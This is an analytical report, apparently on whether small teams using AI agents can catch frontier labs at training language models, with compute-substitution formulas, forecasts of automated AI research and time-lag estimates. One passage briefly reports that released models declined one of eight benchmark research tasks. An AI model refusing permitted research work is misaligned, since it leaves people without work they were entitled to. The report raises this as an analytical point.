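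Even a 21-fold saving would be very large, but DeepSeek's recipe isn't the best available. Magic notes that two newer models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Magic's advantage over Kimi K2 on private code was 31-fold, so its advantage would be about 12-fold over Kimi K3 and 9-fold over Muse Spark. That is close to the "more than 10x" in Magic's title. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release their base models, so we don't know how Magic's recipe compares with theirs. They may have found many of the same improvements.

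The $0.5 million covers one successful run, but not the experiments that led to the recipe, the wages of the people who ran them, or the private data. Magic says its early attempts at larger models kept failing in many ways, and that it had to make training stable before it could improve anything. Someone with only Magic's budget for the final run, and none of what it had learned since 2024, could not repeat the result. Mirendil's figure of under $10 million does include preliminary experiments.

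Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the architecture, the optimizer, the training objective and the data, whose effects multiplied. Each change can be small, since thirty that each make training 14% more efficient together give a fiftyfold improvement. The hard part is finding thirty that still work in a large model, and Magic found that many tricks from the nanoGPT speedrun did not work at that scale.

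This explanation describes the methods but not whether people or agents found them. Magic wants to automate AI research, so agents have probably written some of its code and run some of its experiments. Its result therefore can't show what a small team does without agents, but it does show that the recipe can matter enormously.

It also shows why the question "agents or methods?" is slightly misleading. If an agent finds a better optimizer, the model benefits from both, and its developer can truthfully credit either one. Magic's largest model beat DeepSeek's base model by 4% at predicting code. Mirendil-Base beat the same DeepSeek model by 9% on different code, and Mirendil credits agents. The two companies might have worked in quite similar ways but emphasised different things.

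### What anyone can download

Much of the training recipe is public, including Marin's data pipeline. A newcomer who copies its mixture of texts benefits from the team's thousand or so small experiments without running any of them or knowing how to. The copied mixture is not perfect, since the best one depends on the model's purpose and size, but it is a much better starting point than a guess.

Karpathy's nanochat does the same for code. It is a complete, working set of programs for training a small language model. Its public leaderboard records how each improvement changed the training time, so it is one of the few places where an outsider can separate the contribution of agents from that of better public data. Switching to a different dataset cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 44 minutes, and changes found by Karpathy's agent cut it by about 13 more.

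Those shares depend on the rules, though. An agent allowed to choose datasets might have found the same one and earned credit for both.

Vergnes's 3.8-billion-parameter model shows how far a hobbyist can get. Training it took eight chips 43 hours and cost $998, or $2.90 per GPU-hour. At that scale, a failed run costs a few hundred dollars, and all the chips can fit in one machine, which avoids most of the trouble SmolLM3's developers had with their cluster. Magic's $0.5 million run cost about 500 times as much. Public code and data help with both, but a mistake in the larger run could cost more than most hobbyists earn in a year.

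Cheaper compute doesn't explain Magic's result. SmolLM3's 200,000 GPU-hours would cost about $600,000 at Karpathy's price of $3 per hour, or about $3 per 10¹⁸ operations. Magic's run comes to about $3.20 per 10¹⁸ operations. At nearly the same price per operation, Magic got much better predictions from the same amount of compute.

### Separating the causes

The start-ups with the most impressive results tend to have several advantages at once. Recursive and Mirendil both have agents, plenty of money, staff from frontier labs and access to everything other developers publish. Because both companies have all four advantages, comparing their models cannot show which of them mattered.

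An experiment could test whether agents reduce the need for people who have led large pretraining runs. A funder would recruit teams of such people and teams of competent programmers without that experience. Each team would get $100,000, the same chips and three months to train a coding model, which the organisers would score on a hidden test. Half the teams in each group, chosen at random, would be allowed to use agents, but would have to pay for them from the $100,000. Everyone could read published papers and download public code.

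Suppose that without agents the experts average 60 points and the novices 20. If agents raise the experts to 75 and the novices to 55, the gap between them falls from 40 points to 20, and agents have partly replaced expertise. If agents instead raise the experts to 80 and the novices to 30, both groups do better but the gap grows to 50. We can't tell from successful start-ups' reports which of these outcomes is happening, because the reports include no novices.

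Such an experiment would need about 32 teams in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap as large as the typical variation between teams. That is 128 teams and $12.8 million, and 64 of the teams would be made up of people who are very hard to hire. The same design would need only about $26,000 of compute with the $200 tasks from Induction Labs' FrontierML, but it would leave out the cluster failures and costly decisions for which experience seems to matter most.

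Published methods are the hardest of the four to isolate, because an agent without internet access still has what its model learned from papers and code during training. One partial solution is to give an old open-weight model the newest papers and compare it with a new model that has only old papers. If the old model did nearly as well, the methods would account for most of the performance.

Several studies cover parts of this design. FrontierML gave a human researcher and agents the same tasks and budgets, and the human won, but it did not compare people who had agents with people who did not. Anthropic's study of coding sessions included experts and beginners, but everyone had an agent and chose their own tasks.

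In a randomised trial in 2025, METR let 16 experienced open-source programmers use AI on some of their tasks, chosen at random. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and the tasks were software maintenance rather than model training, so we can infer little about today's agents from the 19% figure. But the programmers' mistake is a good reason to be careful with any company's own impression of how much its agents helped.

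Developers could provide useful evidence with much less effort by keeping better records. For every change in the final model, a team could note who proposed it, who wrote the code, and how much worse a small model performs without it. If Recursive did this for Flint, the records would show how much of the improvement came from the Eureka Machine's ideas, though not whether Recursive's researchers would have had the same ideas a few weeks later.

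## Who gains when research labour becomes cheap

Frontier labs get the same agents as start-ups, usually earlier and in larger numbers, so whether a start-up gains ground depends on what it and the labs were each short of before.

Small teams may gain more than large labs because the labs already have experts. If an agent can do the work of an engineer who knows why training runs fail, it helps a start-up with no such engineer more than a lab that already has fifty. The lab's researchers also often have to wait for chips, so extra help is less useful to them.

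The leading labs may gain the most because they have the most chips. Agents produce ideas and code that have to be tested, and testing takes chips. A lab with a hundred times as many chips can test a hundred times as many ideas, provided it has enough staff to think of them, write the code and read the results. Agents remove the limit set by staff numbers, but a start-up with a few dozen chips soon has more ideas than it can test.

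The two sides disagree about how far extra labour can make up for missing compute.

### A formula for labour and compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, approaches this with a standard formula from economics:

Y = (0.5 L^r + 0.5 K^r)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is labour (people and agents), K is the compute available for experiments, and r sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If r is 1, they are fully interchangeable, and Y is their average. As r approaches 0, Y approaches the square root of L × K, so a team with a quarter of another's compute can match its pace with four times the labour. If r is below 0, fixed compute limits Y, however much labour is added. With K fixed at 1, the limit is 32 if r is −0.2, about 6 if r is −0.4,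 and 2 if r is −1.

Suppose a lab has 1 unit of labour and 1 of compute, and a small team has 0.01 of each. For any r, the lab's output is 1 and the team's is 0.01. Agents then raise labour to 100 units for both. If r is near 0, the lab's output rises to about √(100 × 1) = 10 and the team's to about √(100 × 0.01) = 1, so the team goes from 1% of the lab's output to 10%. If r is −1, the lab's output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or about 2, and the team's to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/0.01), or about 0.02, so both roughly double and the team stays at about 1% of the lab's output.

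| r | Lab's output (1 before agents) | Team's output (0.01 before agents) | Team's share of the lab's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 35.5 | 32.5 | 92% |
| near 0 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 0.15 | 2.6% |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 0.053 | 1.4% |
| −1 | 2.0 | 0.020 | 1.0% |

When r is near 0, the team is still far behind the lab, but it now does research as fast as the lab used to. That speed helps little in a race, but it matters a great deal if the lab's old pace was enough to produce something dangerous.

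### When labour has to be bought

The example ignores the compute needed to run agents. If the team and the lab use the same share of their compute for agents, the team has 1% of the lab's agents as well as 1% of its experiments. With 1% of both inputs, the team produces 1% of the lab's output for any value of r, so agents don't help it catch up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models agent labour as the compute available for running agents multiplied by the work that each unit of compute supports. When agents learn to do more kinds of research task, a fixed stock of chips provides less compute for each. More efficient agents ease the problem, but they do so for everyone. The model deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it covers only labour. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts a similar effect in universities,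 where two equally able researchers will produce unequal bodies of work if their budgets differ. Falling prices reduce this effect but don't remove it.

AI agents cost far less than human experts, but they can cost more than the chip they run experiments on. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models and human experts direct experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. A run with a human expert cost $9,123, while the average run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. The chip accounted for at most about $100 of that $282, at their price of $2.50 an hour, so most of the money went on the agents. On a run with a thousand chips, which costs $2,500 an hour, the cost of an agent that watches the logs is negligible. The assumption that labour is free is therefore most accurate for big experiments, few of which a small team can afford.

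### What the formula leaves out

This analysis leaves out several advantages of the leading labs. Y measures only research output, but a lab with a hundred times the compute can also use the same ideas to train a much larger model. It could also use its agents to earn money for more chips, so its compute, K, would not stay fixed.

Other omitted factors favour the small team. It can copy published methods rather than discover everything it uses. Large organisations also waste effort when people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's reviews, and a hundredfold increase in labour could make this worse.

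The formula also treats labour as a quantity, so enough poor researchers equal a good one. To show how implausible this is, Tadepalli asks how many first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Finally, the example applies the formula far outside the range in which r is usually estimated. According to Forethought, economists usually estimate r where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. In the example, the team's ratio of labour to compute rises by a factor of 10,000.

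### Estimates of r

Economists' estimates of r for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, with −0.4 for American manufacturing. Forethought thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory and that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Researchers can use smaller trials, design them better and stop the bad ones early, and agents may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. With r in Forethought's range, the small team would end up with between 2.6% and 10% of the lab's output.

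Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from AI company data, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When chips get cheaper compared with wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour will buy a lot more compute per employee. The four companies did so, and the size of the response implies that r is about 0.61. At that value, the small team would reach 92% of the lab's output.

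But the result reverses if research depends on experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they found almost no substitution, which would leave the team at 1%.

The data can't show which version is right. The paper has only 27 observations, one per company per year. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so the paper assumes it was always a third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. One of the paper's own checks, which calculates compute prices differently, lowers the more optimistic estimate of r from 0.61 to about −0.12. That change alone would cut the team's share from 92% to about 4%.

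The best argument against the pessimistic version is that algorithmic progress apparently did not slow over the past decade. Forethought argues that it should have slowed if near-frontier experiments were essential, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute and the number of such experiments fell. Still, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is right that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research.

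### What researchers expected

Another way to estimate r is to ask people who do the work. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each person at their company, giving it 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, the company had enough extra compute to run the copies, so labour was in effect free.

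Most of the five researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main limit. Their estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, and another thought sixty years of progress would take three. In the formula, a 900-fold rise in labour doubles output if r is −1 and multiplies it by 20 if r is about −0.07. The researchers' estimates therefore cover nearly the whole range that matters, and the small team's share would be anywhere from 1% to about 6%.

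The researchers' remarks about particular kinds of work are more useful than the totals. They said that the time needed to write code limits small experiments more than compute does, and one said that talent limits fine-tuning more than compute does. Better engineering would speed up very large runs less, because teams usually find the bugs in smaller runs first, so the large runs lose little time to them. Some methods work only in large models.

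On this account, r varies with the type of work. It is high for fine-tuning, building harnesses and running small trials, where a team with few chips and good agents can do a great deal, but low for methods that have to be tested near full scale. Data can also be the limit. One researcher said this of robotics, where the training data has to come from robots acting in the real world, a process that more agents would not speed up.

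Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and probably biased sample. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place in March 2024, when agents could do little of this work, so nobody was speaking from experience.

### Choosing ideas or running more trials

Many sceptics think that cheap labour matters less than the formula implies, even for the labs. They argue that progress comes mainly from picking the right idea and applying it in a large enough model, so ten times as many small trials would produce far less than ten times the progress. Labs that were short of competent engineers could have afforded to hire more. An idea that works by itself must also work alongside dozens of others in the same model, and making them fit together takes someone who understands the whole system. On this view,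 both sides would still depend on chips and a few senior people if agents could only execute ideas.

AI labs compete hard for good engineers, which suggests they still don't have enough. Besides running extra trials, engineers make each experiment cheaper and easier to set up, and they notice sooner when one has failed. Agents can do this work all night, and a company can start a hundred more of them in a minute.

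The other reply is that agents may learn to choose which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this judgement separately from programming. The model reads the problem, decides which experiment to run and interprets the result, while the same separate agent writes all the code for both models and human experts. If the best expert needs 40 chip-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's judgement has doubled the value of the compute compared with the expert's.

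By this measure, averaged over the tasks, Opus 5.5 made compute worth 2.3 times as much as the best human attempt did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 0.07. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

This is good evidence that the leading agents can plan small experiments at least as well as an expert, but the result has limits. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, though none of the human ones did either. The multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half when the scoring method was withheld on four of the tasks, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The problems were chosen in advance, gave quick and reliable feedback, and needed only one chip. Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed,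 a check the best human runs included from the start.

Choosing experiments better gets more from each chip. An agent that does this helps a weak team more than a strong one, but it can't close a large gap in chips. Suppose a lab has 100 times as many chips as a start-up, and its researchers choose experiments well enough to get four times as much from each chip. The lab's effective advantage is 400 to 1. If both use the same agent to choose experiments, the advantage falls to 100 to 1, because only the difference in chips remains.

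### Moonshot's missing chips

Moonshot has strong researchers, good agents of its own and too few chips. On 19 November 2026, the US began requiring licences for Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was worth at least 15 times what Mirendil spent on compute for its model.

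The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If labour could easily replace compute, a company with Moonshot's talent could avoid most of that delay.

We can't infer the value of r from this case, however. With labour unchanged, the formula gives half the pace, and so a doubled interval, if r is near 0 and Moonshot loses three quarters of its compute, or if r is −1 and it loses two thirds. Those losses are too similar to tell apart without knowing how much of Moonshot's compute is abroad. A release also requires a full training run, in which labour can hardly substitute for chips. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, is supposed to be much larger than Kimi K3 (Chen,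 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*), so it would need more compute even if the research went perfectly.

Kimi K3 is uncertain evidence for the opposite view. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that it came close to the leading American systems although Moonshot had comparatively little compute. But *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build it. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official is right, Moonshot had more compute than it appeared to, and part of its success came from other companies' models.

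Distillation helps developers get around shortages of people and compute, because a stronger model's answers supply training data that would otherwise take both to produce. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. But the companies that own the stronger models can make distillation harder. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, one source told The Business Times.

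Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size. If that holds up, ingenuity in the design has replaced some of the compute a larger model would need.

### Access to the best agents

In the formula, both sides have equally good agents, but the labs use their own models before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. Open-weight agents, the only kind that no supplier can withdraw, are some months behind the best commercial ones.

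Jaffe and Sherburn found that the value the best agents add to compute has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continues, a lab that uses a model for three months before releasing it will have agents that get twice as much out of each chip as its customers' agents do. A team whose open-weight agents are six months behind the lab's will get a quarter as much as the lab. The same delay matters more when progress is faster. Before December 2025, when the doubling took 14 months, a team six months behind would have got about three quarters as much as the lab.

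The three-month figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months, and it measures how quickly an agent reaches a given score. The quality of the agents' final results has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of accelerating. A team that can wait for its experiments to finish therefore loses less than the three-month figure implies.

Released models may also refuse some of the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both declined one of the eight tasks in TasteVal. Outsiders have to work within such restrictions, which a lab can presumably remove for its own staff.

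Chip controls aimed at Moonshot could also slow many small teams, in any country, that rely on its open-weight agents. If Moonshot released a new agent once a year instead of every six months, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three. These teams would then be working with older agents unless another open-weight developer released newer ones.

### How many developers this adds

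To build a model, a developer needs money, chips, data, good agents and a reason to build it, as well as talent. If agents remove the need for talent, the only new developers will be those that already have everything else.

AI agents may not enable many more organisations to build frontier models. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion and 30 organisations could pay for one. Nearly all of them could also hire experts, so agents would save them money and time but add hardly any organisations to those that can already build one.

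When models cost less to build, a shortage of experts can limit how many organisations build them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose there are 10,000, each project needs 20 of them, and 5,000 organisations could afford a $10 million model. Only 500 of those organisations could find the staff. If one expert with agents is enough, as Mirendil's result suggests, all 5,000 could go ahead, and the number of projects would again be limited by money.

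Those numbers are invented, except for the size of the research population, and most of the 10,000 already have jobs at the large companies. But they show why the same agents could multiply the number of developers who can build cheaper models while leaving the number of frontier developers almost unchanged. The effect on safety therefore depends on how much it costs to build a dangerous model.

### A fixed level gets cheaper

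That cost falls even if the frontier keeps advancing. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given prediction loss about fourfold a year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $17 million after three years and a little over $1 million after five. In the example above, the many organisations that could not hire experts would then be able to afford the model, and agents would make the biggest difference at that point.

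The paper, from MIT, goes further and argues that small developers will eventually catch up with the frontier as well. It imagines two developers that start with $1,000 each. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Their loss follows a scaling law:

Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the effective compute, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so the leader's gains shrink as its spending grows. Under the paper's assumptions, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 and has fallen to about 0.09 by year ten, although the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much.

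The date of the peak depends heavily on the assumptions. Under the paper's formula, it comes a little over three years after the start, or about ten years with an older scaling law. Murray says roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from MIT's business school.

Even if loss converges, ability may not. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) shows that this depends on how ability is measured. Accuracy on a benchmark can't exceed 100%, so the leader eventually stops improving and the others catch up. The length of task an agent can complete has no such limit, so a lead in it need not shrink. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data, both of which the labs now use heavily.

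Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best models. But the gap between the best models and those with few parameters, a rough proxy for a small training budget, looks constant or growing. Many of the cheap models also come from large companies, so their progress is weak evidence of what a small developer could train.

The argument also depends on everyone getting better algorithms at the same time. If the labs keep theirs secret, a small team has to wait for leaks and publications or find the methods itself. Cheap research labour helps the team find them, most of all if r is near 0, but if r is close to −1 the team depends on what others publish.

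The conclusion about a fixed level is safer because it requires only that chips keep improving and methods spread to some extent, not that anyone catches up. Murray quotes Lynch, who co-wrote the paper, as warning that many people will have access to very strong models in the not-too-distant future, which would make oversight harder. The researchers describe the brief period when only large organisations have such models as a "governance window", in which regulators could develop better safety standards.

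Limits on compute would restrict fine-tuning least. Someone who wants a model for one harmful purpose may be able to adapt an open-weight model that a company has already paid to pretrain. That takes few chips, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought this kind of work was limited mainly by a lack of talent. Cheap agents could therefore increase the number of people who can adapt a strong model by more than the number who can build one.

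## Forecasts of when a small team could match a frontier lab

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of when a small team could match a frontier lab. Forecasters mostly ask when the leading companies will automate their own research. A few have estimated how research teams will change in size, or how far Chinese companies trail American ones. These forecasts provide some of the numbers needed for a rough estimate.

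### Automated research at the leading companies

OpenAI has set a target date but hasn't given a probability of meeting it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company planned to have a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run its own projects, by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI kept the date but described a system that works under human supervision. The company could meet this easier target while people still chose the projects.

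The best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario in which a leading company automates coding and then builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for code.

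Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up those engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made them twice as fast, that the part of the speed-up above 1 doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to a speed-up of 20. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in about May 2028. The AI Futures Project got similar dates by extrapolating company revenue and METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

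In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much bigger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

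Their methods still give dates more than a year apart. The full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. A simple extrapolation of the models' research judgement gives July or September 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. All these dates assume nobody deliberately slows development. The revision also rests mainly on one report about one company, and it is uncertain how much of that company's acceleration AI caused.

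OpenAI's goal and the AI Futures Project's milestones are about the leading AI developers. A company that automated its research in 2027 might pull further ahead of everyone else. The clearest way for followers to benefit is theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a system that automates AI research, and perhaps the model itself.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

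Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

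Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd's own forecast, which was higher than most people's, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

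In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar error. In January, Cotra predicted that METR's time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

*AI 2027* has done well by comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90%. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

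The scenario also predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American company's in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project measured a gap of about seven months. However, the scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by then, and there is no sign that it has.

This record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but not to treat them as accurate to the month. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. The forecasters who expected little effect on national output and employment by now were also right, so AI's capabilities have been a poor guide to how quickly it changes the economy.

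### A model of team size

*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) addresses a question closer to this one, but about universities. In Fourie's model, a leader supplies judgement and the other members carry out tasks. AI takes over a growing share of those tasks at a lower cost. The lower cost lets the leader take on more projects, which creates jobs, but automation also removes jobs. The team may grow at first, but if AI can eventually do every task, the team later shrinks to the leader alone.

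The team is largest when the automated share of tasks reaches

s = (β − r) / (β(1 − r))

Here β measures how strongly output responds to extra work, and r is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do it. With Fourie's benchmark values of 0.6 and 0.10, headcount peaks when AI does 93% of the tasks. A leader who started with ten other members would have about 65 by then, because total work would have grown nearly ninetyfold. Headcount then falls quickly as AI takes over the last 7%.

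To get dates, Fourie converted METR's time horizons into a share of research tasks and ran 20,000 simulations with different parameter values.

| Assumption about adoption | Median date of the peak | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Teams adopt AI at once | early 2027 | mid-2026 to early 2028 |
| Adoption and publication add 0.5 to 2 years | mid-2028 | mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| Adoption stops somewhere between 80% and 100% | mid-2028, if there is a peak | mid-2027 to early 2030 |

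In the last case, only half of the simulations had a peak. Authorship data through 2025 show no detectable effect of AI on team size, which Fourie attributes to how few researchers were using agents by then.

These dates apply to a field in which AI can eventually do all the tasks. Of the 30 fields Fourie examined, only theoretical computer science and "algebra and number theory" come close enough to that condition for the dated test. Artificial intelligence is not among the seven fields that score below the model's threshold for a peak. Taken literally, the benchmark version therefore predicts that AI research teams will grow towards a limit and never shrink. This prediction shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the scores measure how much physical work a field involves and the threshold is sensitive to the cost of AI.

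A bigger problem for this question is that the model doesn't distinguish leaders from followers in AI. It doesn't account separately for the chips that experiments need, and it doesn't include a competitor to catch up with. One person may eventually do the work of today's ten-person team while a company with a thousand people and far more chips does much more.

### The argument that ten people can win

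An older argument supports more optimism about small teams. In software, groups of about ten people have repeatedly overtaken organisations of a thousand, because they waste less effort on coordination and can bet on an unusual idea. DeepMind and OpenAI both began as small groups and overtook much larger companies' research departments, so a prediction in 2015 that ten people could not catch up with Google would have been wrong.

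But OpenAI was no longer small when it led. It credited almost 300 people for their work on GPT-4, released in 2023. The ten founders had a good idea early, then raised money and hired many people. Their history shows that a newcomer can grow into a leader, but not that a team can beat the leaders while still small.

Launching a leading project has also become more expensive. A decade ago, a few million dollars was enough. Frontier labs don't publish what their latest models cost, but if one takes 10²⁷ operations to train, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, it would cost $3.2 billion at the price Magic paid for compute. A large lab probably pays less, but even at a third of that price, a single run would cost more than $1 billion. Recursive's entire $650 million in funding, an amount Anthropic takes in from sales in under four days, would not cover that.

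The argument can still hold if the small team has a much better method. A team with one hundredth of the leader's compute needs a method about a hundred times as efficient, and it has to keep the method secret long enough to benefit.

### From a compute gap to a time lag

A gap in resources can be converted into a gap in time. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Let f be the team's share of the leader's effective compute, and g the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. Some number of years ago, the leader had only as much as the team has now. That number is the lag:

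lag = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

If the team has one hundredth of the leader's effective compute and the leader's compute grows tenfold a year, the team is two years behind, because two years of that growth is a factor of 100.

Past trends suggest somewhat faster growth. Multiplying the yearly growth rates that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use for the leader's spending (3.6-fold), chips (1.4-fold) and algorithms (2.8-fold) gives a g of about 14. The shares in the table are assumptions. A team that spends $10 million, as Mirendil did, would have a share of 1/100 if the leader spent $1 billion and had equally good methods.

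| Situation | Share (f) | Leader's yearly growth (g) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 1/100 | 10 | 24 months |
| Growth at past trends | 1/100 | 14 | 21 months |
| The team's methods are ten times as efficient as the leader's | 1/10 | 14 | 10 months |
| The leader's secret methods are three times as efficient as the team's | 1/300 | 14 | 26 months |
| Progress is 1.9 times as fast for both | 1/100 | 150 | 11 months |

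The last row uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR measured scores on tasks, not effective compute, so the row assumes, as the AI Futures Project's model does, that each further point requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor. The lag is shorter because both sides are moving faster. The team still has a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, so it is no closer to winning, but everyone else has less time to prepare before the team reaches the leader's current level.

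If only the leader speeds up, the lag can be misleading. After a year, the leader's effective compute would have grown 150-fold and the team's 14-fold, so the team's would have fallen from 1/100 of the leader's to less than 1/1,000. But the team would still match the leader's model from 21 months earlier, because that model dates from before the speed-up. The lag would stay the same for nearly two years while the leader pulled far ahead.

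The formula also gives the time the team needs to match the leader's present model. That time depends on how fast the team's own effective compute grows. If the team raises its spending as fast as the leader does, it again needs 21 months, so starting from December 2026 it would match the leader's December 2026 model in about September 2028. If its budget stays fixed, its effective compute grows only about fourfold a year, from cheaper chips and better algorithms, and it would need about three years and four months, until spring 2030. Meanwhile, its lag behind the frontier would grow by nearly six months a year.

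Those two dates are about as close to a direct forecast as the available numbers allow. They rest on the assumptions that the team learns of better algorithms as soon as the leader does and has the expertise, human or artificial, to use its compute well. The formula has no term for talent, but a team that can't diagnose a failing training run may never produce the model its budget could buy.

The formula can be partly checked against real followers. A lag of seven months at a growth rate of 14 implies that the best Chinese developers had about a fifth of the leader's effective compute. But the size of the lag depends on what the test measures. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, two points more than either GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, so on that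 index an open-weight developer had almost caught up with the best released models. On FrontierML, however, with $200 per task, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored half as much as Opus 5.5. Moonshot is also much larger than a ten-person team, and neither comparison includes the labs' unreleased models.

### Why the experts disagree

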